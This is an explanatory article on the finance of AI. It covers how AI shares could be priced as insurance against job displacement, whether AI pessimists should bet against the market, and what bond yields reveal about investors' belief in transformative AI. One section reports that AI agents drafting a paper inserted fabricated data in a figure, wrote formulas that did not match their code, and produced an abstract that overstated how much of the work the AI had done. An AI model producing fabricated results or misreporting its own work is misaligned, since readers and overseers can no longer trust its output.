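The price-dividend ratio is the share price divided by a year's dividends. If the ratio stays the same after a singularity, it is

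price ÷ dividend = A/(1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × m × Γ]

Here p is the yearly chance of a singularity, ξ the chance that it brings extinction, Γ the factor by which it multiplies dividends, and m the weight of a dollar after a singularity. The model sets patience (β) at 0.96, ordinary yearly growth (g) at 2 percent, and dislike of risk (γ) at 4. When γ is 4, a household whose consumption falls to 75 percent of its earlier level values an extra dollar 0.75⁻⁴ = 3.16 times as much as before.

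With a 1 percent chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, the term in square brackets for ordinary shares is 0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2 = 1.028. Multiplying this by 0.905, the value of β(1 + g)^(1−γ), gives A = 0.930 and a price of 13.3 times dividends.

The same formula would put AI shares at 76 times dividends, which is far too high. It assumes that every later singularity would multiply their dividends by 3.2, but companies that already make up most of the economy can't more than double their share of it. The paper therefore calculates the price-dividend ratio of AI shares one singularity at a time.

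| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it brings extinction | AI shares' price ÷ dividend | Other shares' price ÷ dividend | AI ÷ other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 5% | 24.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1 percent yearly chance of the singularity thus makes investors pay about twice as much per dollar of dividends for AI shares as for others. Most of that gap comes from the value of AI shares as insurance. If investors valued a dollar after the singularity the same as one before it, they would pay about 11.8 times dividends for AI shares and 9.7 times for the rest, a ratio of only 1.2.

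A chance of extinction narrows the gap between AI shares and other shares because, in this model, extinction replaces singularities that people would have survived, as in the third row of the three-outcome comparison. At a 20 percent chance of extinction, AI shares lose 23 percent of their value and other shares lose 10 percent.

The ratios are illustrative and don't apply to Anthropic, which pays no dividend. Companies in the S&P 500 trade at well over 50 times dividends, several times the model's figures. The paper notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, as the theory would suggest, but concedes that some of the difference reflects faster earnings growth. The model assumes that a household loses a quarter of its consumption and that AI dividends triple, and nobody has data on a singularity to check either assumption.

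### How AI agents wrote the paper

Chen had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, generate several drafts, and picked the most promising. He then ran a script that had AI agents repeatedly plan changes, rewrite the paper and test it. He kept a record of each round and summarises these records in an appendix he mostly wrote himself.

The first draft missed the core research on displacement and used fabricated data in its opening figure. Its printed formulas also did not match its code. The fabricated data remained until the fourth round, when the agents also found that some valuations were mathematically undefined. In the fifth round, they corrected a misdescription of the paper by Gârleanu and colleagues that Chen would not have published under his name. In most of the later rounds, they fixed one small fault and introduced another. Chen gave up after 36 rounds with two tests still failing,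 and edited the abstract by hand because it claimed that AI had produced all of the analysis, code and prose.

The testing caught serious errors but missed at least one. The paper states that in a more extreme singularity, a dollar becomes 160,000 times as valuable to the household. But the household's consumption halves in that case, so by the paper's own formula a dollar becomes only 0.5⁻⁴ = 16 times as valuable. The paper's conclusion still holds with the smaller number, and the arithmetic behind its main results is correct. The formula reproduces the published ratios for ordinary shares, and the step-by-step method reproduces the doubling for AI shares.

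### Missing markets, a veto and transfers

The insurance premium depends on the household being unable to buy private AI capital, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies. If it could buy enough of this capital, its consumption would grow by 50 percent along with everyone else's. A dollar after the singularity would then be worth about a fifth (1.5⁻⁴) as much as an ordinary dollar, and the household would have little reason to pay extra for shares that pay off then.

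The listings of 2026 made a small part of this capital tradable. Further listings would help only partly, because some of the companies that will displace today's workers may not exist yet. In *Drifting apart*, Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) attribute a significant part of the growth in the stock market's total value to new companies. Those gains go to a small part of the population, while investors in existing companies face the risk that new ones will replace the companies they own.

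Chen's paper also shows how missing markets could distort decisions about AI. Suppose a singularity can turn out well or badly for the household, and the household can stop AI development by permanently giving up 1 percent of its consumption. In the paper's example, 70 percent of the singularities that people survive are good and more than double the household's consumption. The other 30 percent reduce it by a quarter. On average, consumption would be over 70 percent higher after a singularity that people survive.

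The household stops AI development anyway, because it is much more risk-averse in this example (γ = 10) and can't insure against the bad outcome. If it could trade private AI capital, it would let development continue. On this view, people who want to slow AI down may be responding rationally to a loss they can't insure against, even if the economy as a whole would gain. The result depends on the high γ. At 10, a household that loses a quarter of its consumption values an extra dollar nearly 18 times as much as before.

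Government transfers could replace some of the missing insurance. Transfers normally waste some of the money collected, but a large enough singularity would still leave plenty to distribute. In the extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold while the household's share of the total falls to a twentieth of its former level, so the household's consumption halves. If the government taxes the AI owners' consumption at 30 percent and wastes 27 percent of the revenue, the household consumes about 3.5 times as much as it did before the singularity.

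Expected transfers also make AI shares less valuable today, since people who expect government help need less insurance. The paper suggests designing such transfers in advance, to take effect only if a singularity occurs. It does not explain why the government could still tax AI owners, who would then control most of the economy.

### What share returns suggest so far

Good insurance has a low average return, and its return is lowest when nothing bad happens. In the three-outcome example, an AI share bought for 153 pays 100 if the future is ordinary, so the buyer loses 35 percent. Since no singularity has happened, AI shares that people held as insurance should have lagged behind the rest of the market.

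Recent returns look quite different. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) tracks how much people used more than 400 language models from January 2024 to April 2026. The data cover 380 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process) from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI companies. The paper ranks listed companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use. Shares in the fifth of companies with the strongest link returned 0.6 percentage points a week more than shares in the fifth with the weakest, or more than 30 points a year.

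Borri and colleagues still found a significant, though smaller, difference after allowing for the rally in chip shares, and again after removing the weeks when leading developers released models. But their ranking doesn't separate AI developers from other companies, since retail was the industry with the strongest positive link.

The high returns don't refute the insurance theory, because investors may have been raising their estimates of the chance of displacement. If they raise that chance from 5 to 6 percent and lower the chance of the ordinary outcome by the same amount, the share in the example rises from 153 to 164 and the bond only from 103 to 104. Existing shareholders earn a high return, even though the share insures them as well as it did before. Borri and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that investors were revising their expectations about which companies AI would help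 or displace. The data cover only two years of rapid change, which isn't enough to distinguish such revisions from a lasting reward for holding AI shares.

In a second study, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and tested whether shares that respond to each type earn different returns. Only news in the "misinformation" category had a reliable effect. Shares that rose with such news earned about half a percentage point a month more than shares that fell with it. The effect may not concern misinformation, however, because the category's largest peaks came from news about AI laws and policy.

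The category that includes job losses had no reliable effect, which counts slightly against the idea that investors pay for protection from displacement. But that category also covers inequality, energy use and environmental damage, which could push different companies' shares in opposite directions and hide an effect. There was too little news about the safety and failures of AI systems to construct a measure, so Shen couldn't test whether investors price the danger that the AI companies themselves emphasise.

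### Whose losses the price includes

If a company's decision moved one percentage point of probability from the ordinary future to extinction, its shares in the three-outcome example would fall from 153 to 152, or 0.65 percent. For Anthropic's existing shares, worth $1.6 trillion on 3 December, that would be a loss of about $10 billion. The added risk would amount to more than 80 million expected deaths, one percent of the world's population. The company's owners would therefore lose roughly $130 for each expected death, whereas American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million.

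The $130 is the value of payments that shareholders would no longer receive, not an estimate of what a life is worth. People who own no shares affect the price only as customers, workers or voters whose behaviour changes the company's profits. The price even leaves out the shareholders' own deaths, because selling the share wouldn't make its owner any safer, so a shareholder might give up everything to avoid extinction and still value the share at $152.

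Moving one percentage point of probability from the ordinary outcome to displacement raises the share's value by 11, even though it makes workers without shares poorer. The share price also leaves out benefits to people who don't own shares. If Claude helped to cure a disease and competition kept the cure cheap, patients would gain far more than Anthropic's shareholders.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much consumption a hypothetical social planner, who weighs the interests of the whole population, would sacrifice to remove the risk of extinction by AI. The planner would give up a substantial part of consumption even when the long-run risk looks "almost negligible", especially if the planner cares about the distant future and AI would otherwise bring fast growth, since faster growth means there is more to lose.

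Chen's model can't supply this missing social value, because its calculation of whether to stop AI gives extinction a score of zero and every possible standard of living a negative score. Taken literally, this means the household would rather be extinct than alive. The choice is deliberate and makes stopping AI harder to justify, so a realistic penalty for extinction would strengthen the household's case for a veto. But it also means that the model is about displacement and can't help estimate how much humanity should pay to survive.

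### Should people who expect doom bet against the market?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe should bet on falling share prices. Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), an early version of this argument, says that even if nobody can profit from the apocalypse itself, markets should fall when the first signs appear, and anyone who bet on the fall could use the money to relieve suffering in the time left.

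The simplest reply is that no one could collect a payout if AI killed everyone. The writer Tom Chivers expects AI to enrich the economy enormously, with some risk that it kills everyone. He therefore considers betting against shares a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies.

The three-outcome example supports him. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 12 percent, when market prices imply 2 percent, values the share at 143 and the bond at 93, so both look overpriced by 10. If this pessimist sells a borrowed share for 153 and buys bonds with the proceeds at 103 each, the bonds are worth about 138 by the pessimist's own estimate and the share owed is worth 143, so the bet loses money even if the pessimist is right about the risk.

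A better trade for this person would be to borrow money and spend it while it is still useful. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, for example, suggest borrowing cheaply to fund AI safety work if markets are wrong about how soon transformative AI will arrive. But few people can borrow enough to do this on a large scale, because lenders want collateral or regular repayments that start long before the predicted catastrophe. Short selling doesn't solve this, since the broker normally keeps the proceeds as security and can demand more collateral if the share price rises, as Zhipu's did.

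Cowen's newer proposal avoids most of these limits. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) recommends keeping ordinary investments and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only after a large fall in prices. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. The buyer needs no loan and can't lose more than they paid for the option. Cowen expects most bad scenarios to include a period of visible disaster well before everyone dies, which would give the buyer time to cash in.

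Whether the puts are worth buying depends on timing and on that intermediate stage. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and the right to sell it at 70 within a year costs 1. If the index falls to 40, the option pays 30. The buyer therefore breaks even if the chance of such a fall is one in thirty each year, or one in sixty if a dollar is worth twice as much after the crash.

Suppose someone sees a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade and thinks half of such catastrophes would begin with a crash of that size. The chance of such a crash is then about 1 in 200 per year, which is too low to justify buying the puts by itself. The puts would also pay out in crashes unrelated to AI, but sellers already price those in. Someone who expected an obvious disaster by the end of 2027 would have a much better reason to buy.

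Many people who worry about AI also expect share prices to rise sharply before anything goes wrong. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that most of the investment advice they have given him was optimistic, such as buying Nvidia. Some recommend options that pay if the whole market surges. He argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, the two usual answers to Cowen are that these people are buying Nvidia and that markets can't price an event nobody can foresee.

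Cowen finds the first answer too easy, because a share can earn a normal return even if its owner's theory is wrong, whereas losing money on a put hurts. On the second, he thinks bad pricing makes the puts a better buy. Some of his opponents told him that a deceptive AI would give no warning. That would defeat his strategy, but they must also believe that nothing will alarm investors beforehand.

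His argument succeeds against people who predict a visible, fairly early disaster but do nothing to insure themselves. It doesn't support his suspicion that the worriers don't really believe what they say. Many of them predict a boom followed by a sudden end, which would make the puts a poor purchase. Jacob Coxon probably gave up valuable stock when he resigned from Anthropic, which is better evidence of sincerity than buying a few thousand dollars of options would be.

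### AI shares as a personal hedge

Holding AI shares as a hedge makes the most sense for someone whose work AI could replace and who owns little else that would gain value if that happened. Suppose an accountant earning $100,000 a year spends $20,000 on the AI shares in the three-outcome example, at 153 each. After displacement the shares pay about $78,000. In the ordinary future they pay $13,000, so the protection has cost $7,000. The $78,000 replaces less than ten months of salary. To make up for ten years on half pay, the accountant would have to invest about $128,000. People with modest savings may need the insurance most, but they can't buy much of it.

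The argument also requires money to remain useful. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* contends that money will be useless in both of the futures that Anthropic's staff foresee, because either everyone will be dead or AI will have made money irrelevant. If a dollar had no value in the displacement outcome, the share and the bond would both be worth 93, and there would be no insurance premium. But other futures are possible between those two. An accountant could lose a job years before food and housing became free, and Chen's model describes that kind of period.

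A more practical objection is that the shares may fail to pay. Competition could pass the gains on to customers, or the winner could be a company that hasn't listed or doesn't exist yet. A government facing mass unemployment might tax AI profits heavily or take over the companies. Owning shares in many AI companies helps with the first two problems but not with the third.

The price of AI shares can also collapse before any displacement happens. Cowen notes that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026. He didn't find the loss especially worrying for AI's progress, but that progress is separate from the return on AI shares. A worker who had to sell after such a fall would lose money and no longer be insured against displacement.

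Many investors already hold more of this hedge than they realise. About 44 percent of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does, according to CNA's *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026). Moving money into bonds reduces that exposure less than it used to, because AI companies had issued about $466 billion of bonds by October 2026, more than four times the previous year's pace.

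For people who work in AI, buying AI shares adds to a risk they already have. An engineer at a chip company who keeps most of their savings in AI shares could lose their job and much of those savings in the same month if spending on AI fell. Anthropic's employees are even more exposed, since much of their pay is in its stock. They would be better protected if they sold some of it when the lock-up allows and bought assets that don't depend on AI.

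## Interest rates as a test of belief in transformative AI

A government bond pays a fixed sum on a fixed date, and its price today depends on how much people expect to want the money then. If investors as a group expected AI to transform the economy or to kill everyone, they would want to save a different amount, and the price of every long-term bond would change, even though government bonds give their holders no stake in any AI company.

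The test uses the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Since 1997 the US government has sold bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield, the yearly return to someone who holds them until they mature, measures the real rate almost directly. A bond's yield rises when its price falls.

### Boom and doom push rates the same way

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a simple observation about saving. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. In both cases people lend less, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. The standard rule is

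r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (the yearly rate at which people prefer consumption now to consumption later), δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth of consumption per person. The curvature, γ, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

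With 1 percent impatience, a curvature of 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which Chow and colleagues use as their definition of transformative AI that goes well, gives a rate of 31 percent if it is certain. Adding an extinction risk of 1 percent a year raises the rate by one percentage point.

If a boom is possible but not certain, the interest rate is lower than average growth would imply, because savers need money most in the futures without a boom and so give those futures more weight than their probability. A 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth and a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth average 4.8 percent, which would imply a rate of 5.8 percent. The table instead weights each future by the value of a dollar in it, and assumes that the boom would begin at once and last until the bond pays. If investors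 see a 10 percent chance of the boom, a ten-year bond that pays $1 is worth (0.9/1.02¹⁰ + 0.1/1.3¹⁰)/1.01¹⁰ = $0.675, a yield of 4.0 percent. The extinction risk multiplies that value by 0.99¹⁰, which lowers it to $0.610 and raises the yield to 5.1 percent.

| What investors believe | One-year rate | Ten-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
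| 10% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 2% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 2% growth, and 1% yearly extinction risk | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 10% chance of the boom, and the extinction risk | 6.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% |

The possible boom barely raises the thirty-year rate. Even if money became worthless in a boom, a 10 percent chance of one could lower the price of a thirty-year bond by at most 10 percent, which would raise its annual yield by about 0.35 percentage points. Long-term yields can therefore reveal a confident, widely shared belief in transformative AI, but they don't reliably show whether investors put the chance at 1 percent or 10 percent.

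The level of the rate also depends heavily on the curvature. Chow and colleagues give a usual range that corresponds to values of γ between 0.5 and 5. With 2 percent growth and 1 percent impatience, the rule gives a rate from 2 to 11 percent. Changes in rates are more informative than their level if people's impatience and curvature stay the same.

### Whether rates have followed growth

Chow and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of real rates. The first came from inflation-linked bonds, with data starting in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States, plus series from ten other countries. For the second, they took ordinary ten-year bond yields from a wider group of countries and subtracted professional forecasts of inflation over the same ten years. The forecasts cover 89 countries and about thirty years. Where they had the data, they also subtracted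 an estimate of the government's default risk, based on the price of insurance against default.

They then compared these rates with the forecasters' growth expectations. Real rates were higher when expected growth was higher, and tended to rise when forecasters raised their growth forecasts. High ten-year real rates were also followed by faster growth over the next ten years. To check that growth was the cause, they looked at bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth without a central bank decision, and found that rates rose. In the June 2026 version, real rates are still correlated with both expected and actual growth.

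Earlier research had mostly found a weak link, or none, between growth and real interest rates. Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015) reported little support for the idea that long-run growth is the main driver of real rates. Chow and colleagues blame the way such studies measure expected inflation, usually by projecting recent inflation forward. In September 2023 American inflation was 3.7 percent, while professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent for the year ahead. Using recent inflation instead of the forecast would understate the real rate by one percentage point, as much as many of the differences in growth under study.

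Studies of short-term rates have a further problem, because rates can also affect growth. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, growth slows, so high rates and low growth appear together for a year or two. Over ten years or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, so this effect should fade.

The newer evidence makes the direction of the rule credible for ordinary changes in growth. But 37 years of British data contain fewer than two non-overlapping twenty-year periods, so the long-horizon comparisons rest on few independent observations. Expected growth was also not near 30 percent in any country in the data, so predictions for that case rest on theory.

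### Thirty model releases

If AI news changes what investors believe, bond yields should move when the news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines yields around major model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The bonds are US Treasuries with maturities of one to thirty years and TIPS of two to twenty years.

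Yields at some maturities fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points between thirty trading days before a model release and thirty after it. A fall of that size raises the price of a thirty-year bond with a single payment at maturity by about 3 percent. Most of the decline began in the two or three weeks before the release, which could reflect leaks, since outside experts often try models early.

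Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number of releases in each year the same. With a window of fifteen trading days on each side, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, random dates produced a result as extreme as the real one about 4 percent of the time. With thirty days on each side, the figure was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance. A second test, which shifted the bond data against the release dates, gave weaker evidence, with figures of 8 and 15 percent.

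The pattern was clearer when the releases were grouped by how forecasts of AI progress changed around them. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, forecasters estimate when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests of general intelligence. Around 17 of the releases, the typical forecast moved earlier and yields fell significantly. In the shorter window, random dates matched that result less than 1 percent of the time. Around the other 13 releases, the forecast moved later and yields showed no reliable change.

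The result holds when any one release date is dropped, which matters because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. It loses statistical significance when certain sets of two or three dates are dropped. At long maturities, it holds after controlling for economic news, stock-market volatility and the tone of news coverage. Its direction is the same in each year from 2023 to 2025.

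The overlap between release windows is a more serious weakness. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and each window covers about 61 trading days, so an average day that year belonged to about four windows. The statistical method can separate the overlapping effects only by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. Also, if 30 releases had each permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, yields should have dropped by three percentage points, but by March 2026 the thirty-year real yield was the highest in at least twenty years. Other forces may have pushed it up by more, or the declines may have faded after the six weeks that the study follows.

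*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) builds on an earlier version of the study. It reports that yields fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. The bond market's reaction may therefore depend on who gains from a new model as well as how capable it is.

Andrews and Farboodi also applied their method to the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price. Apart from brief movements early in the window, neither behaved reliably differently around model releases than around random dates. This is only weak evidence that investors were indifferent to the releases, because Nvidia's shares rose so much and were so volatile over the period that even a sizeable reaction would be hard to detect.

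### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The simplest model treats all investors as one person who can insure against everything. In that model, if the curvature of utility is 2, the falls in interest rates imply that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance investors assign to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, where an extreme outcome is either extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters.

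Under the second explanation, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction fell by a total of 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases. They must then have started with an estimate of at least 2.9 percent a year, or 59 percent over 30 years, which is hard to believe of the bond market in 2022. There is also direct evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Neither ordinary bonds nor TIPS pay anything useful after extinction, so a lower chance of it should raise the prices of both by the same percentage. Long-term ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS around the releases, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

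Several economists have proposed explanations for how good AI news could lower yields without lowering expected growth. In one, the gains go to people who own shares, while people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income and so save more. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model of this kind, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes its main result, that growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls close to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Björkegren's finding fits this account fairly well, since a free model that anyone can run should spread the gains more widely than a closed one.

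Another explanation is that rich households save a larger share of their gains than other people do. When AI makes them richer, they invest more, partly in government bonds. This can happen even if AI leaves no one worse off.

Faster growth could also lower Treasury yields by improving the government's finances. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) calculate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, because a larger economy generates more tax revenue. If investors fully believed in that growth, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Official projections show the debt rising from 100 percent of annual national output to 172 percent by 2055. With an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth, it would level off near 124 percent.

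If AI news made the debt safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this. But governments that borrow in their own currency can let inflation shrink their debts instead of defaulting, and default insurance doesn't cover that. Ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS, as one would expect if investors had become less worried about inflation.

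In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the asset manager PIMCO accepts both the fiscal and the precautionary-saving explanations, and expects AI to hold real rates down in the medium term. PIMCO cites Andrews and Farboodi's study, so its view is not independent evidence.

None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" releases were not very bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average forecast rose by 1.3 points around the good releases and by 0.5 points even around the bad ones. Most of those changes came in 2022 and 2023. After that, the forecast was already above 95 percent.

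### A small fear can hide a large hope

Fear of losing income can cancel the effect of a possible boom on interest rates, even when the odds of that loss are surprisingly low. For a saver who expects growth of 2 percent a year, discounts the future by 1 percent a year and has a utility curvature of 2, the ten-year rate is 5.1 percent.

| What the saver believes about the next ten years | Ten-year rate |
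|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 5.1% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth a year | 6.2% |
| 2% chance that their consumption halves | 4.1% |
| Both | 5.1% |
| 10% chance that their consumption halves | 0.9% |

In the fourth row, the saver puts the chance of an upheaval at 12 percent, yet the interest rate is the same as if they expected none. A one-in-ten chance of boom or extinction can lower a bond's value by at most a tenth. But someone whose consumption has halved values each dollar four times as much as they do today, so a small chance of hardship can raise the bond's value by far more than its probability, much as it made AI shares valuable as insurance.

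In Chow and colleagues' formula, greater uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate, and they accept that news which makes some people poorer could also push rates down. They argue that a big enough boom for nearly everyone would still raise rates overall. That holds if governments or markets spread the gains, so the test depends on an assumption about who benefits.

Interest rates could rise well before transformative AI arrives, even though everyone wants to save more to get a share of the AI economy. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people expect that those with more wealth will control more of the AI systems that replace human workers. They therefore accept a lower ordinary return on capital, because owning it also gives them a claim on future AI labour. Suppose a machine earns 4 percent a year in rent and its owner values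 that claim at another 3 percent a year. A loan gives the lender no such claim, so the borrower has to pay about 7 percent interest.

Expecting growth may also not make people less eager to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", since it can include new products that people want to save for. If AI is likely to produce a treatment that adds twenty healthy years and costs $200,000, a middle-aged person has a strong reason to save for it, however rich they expect to become. People who care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours would also keep saving through a boom that enriched everyone equally. Chow and colleagues accept both arguments as they apply to a boom, but point out that the risk of extinction should raise rates regardless.

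### Borrowers, bets and mistakes

Rates depend on borrowers as well as savers. A government that runs large deficits has to offer higher yields to sell its bonds, and so do companies that borrow to build data centres, whether or not lenders expect transformative AI. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin mentions a $27 billion bond from Meta and thinks such borrowing is probably raising rates already, but he attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks' efforts to control inflation. Heavy borrowing makes a high yield weaker evidence of belief in AI and a moderate yield somewhat stronger evidence of doubt, since AI is not the only thing pushing the yield up.

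An investor who expects transformative AI soon could try to profit by shorting long-term bonds. If the thirty-year real yield rose from 2.75 to 3.75 percent, a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity would lose about 25 percent of its value. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that traders could make $1 trillion in the Treasury market alone if investors were badly wrong about AI. The trader needs to wait only until enough other investors change their minds, not until the bonds mature.

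That could still take longer than the trader can hold the position. If the yield first fell by half a percentage point, the same bond would gain about 16 percent and the short seller would lose that amount. A fund manager whose clients check results every quarter may not survive several years of such losses. The few funds that take transformative AI seriously are also small compared with a government debt as large as the country's yearly output.

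Markets may also be poor at forecasting transformative AI. They value companies fairly well partly because investors who judge companies correctly make money and have more to invest, while those who judge badly lose influence. Nobody has built up a record by forecasting transformations on the scale of the industrial revolution. Chow and colleagues already allowed for this in their 2023 post, which left open whether transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

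*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) drew a firmer conclusion, arguing in an appendix that low interest rates and ordinary asset prices showed that investors did not expect artificial general intelligence soon. It predicted that if they did, rates would be high, AI assets would be expensive, and companies that AI could replace would be cheap. This was a reasonable description of investors in 2023 but weak support for a probability below 1 percent, because raising the chance of transformation by 2043 from 1 to 10 percent would change a twenty-year yield by only about half a percentage point.

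AI assets became expensive over the next three years, so anyone who had treated the ordinary prices of 2023 as conclusive evidence about AI's future would have missed a large rise. That rise doesn't refute the paper's forecast for 2043, which can't be tested yet.

### Real yields beside AI share prices

Halperin put the thirty-year real yield at 2.75 percent on 31 March 2026, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. The 5 percent yield on ordinary ten-year Treasuries in mid-September meant a real yield of 2.5 to 3 percent if investors expected inflation of 2 to 2.5 percent.

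The amount of belief in transformative AI that the thirty-year figure could reflect depends on what the yield would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The table treats the bond as a single payment and assumes that money will be useless after either a boom or extinction.

| Thirty-year real yield without AI | Chance of boom or extinction within thirty years that would raise it to 2.75% |
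|---|---|
| 1% | 40% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 2.5% | 7% |
| 2.75% | none |

So the yield alone is compatible with serious expectations about the 2050s, particularly if fear of job loss is holding it down. Shorter bonds put tighter limits on what investors could be expecting. An even chance that money will be useless in ten years should add about seven points to the ten-year real yield. If that yield was 3 percent in September and would have been 1 percent without AI, the same reasoning allows a chance of about 18 percent, or less if the yield without AI would have been higher. This matches Halperin's reading. He thinks markets are not pricing in 30 percent growth in the next five or ten years, "maybe even the next 20", though he considers a rapid acceleration possible later. He also notes that growth of 5 percent would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates.

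High share prices don't contradict this, because shares can be expensive without any expectation of an economic explosion. For the stock market as a whole, faster growth might not raise prices at all. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, the standard formula for the price of a share is

price ÷ yearly dividend = 1/(r − g) = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

With a curvature of 1, growth drops out of the formula because higher future dividends and the higher discount rate cancel. If impatience is 3 percent and growth doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the price falls from 20 to about 14 times dividends with a curvature of 2, but rises from 50 to 100 times dividends with a curvature of 0.5. A company such as Anthropic can gain in every case if its profits grow much faster than the economy.

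| What most investors believe | Real interest rates | AI shares | Compatible with 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies will earn large profits in an economy that grows normally | Little change | High | Yes |
| AI's owners will gain while many other people lose income | Low or unchanged | High | Yes |
| Transformation is likely, but only after about 2056 | Little change, even at thirty years | Possibly higher | Yes |
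| 30 percent growth for nearly everyone within ten years | Far higher | Unclear | No |
| Extinction within ten years is likely | Far higher | Low | No |

The first belief needs the fewest assumptions. Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic is close to it, and Halperin compares the possible outcome to the late 1990s. The second belief has some support from the falls in yields around closed-model releases, but anyone who holds it also has to explain why real yields were still so high overall after those falls.

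However, Anthropic's share price may not reflect what most investors believe, because its small float allows a fairly small number of enthusiasts to set the price. They can't do the same with Treasuries, which pension funds, banks and foreign governments buy for reasons that have little to do with AI. If these enthusiasts expect superintelligence by 2030, that belief may affect Anthropic's share price but have almost no effect on the real interest rate.
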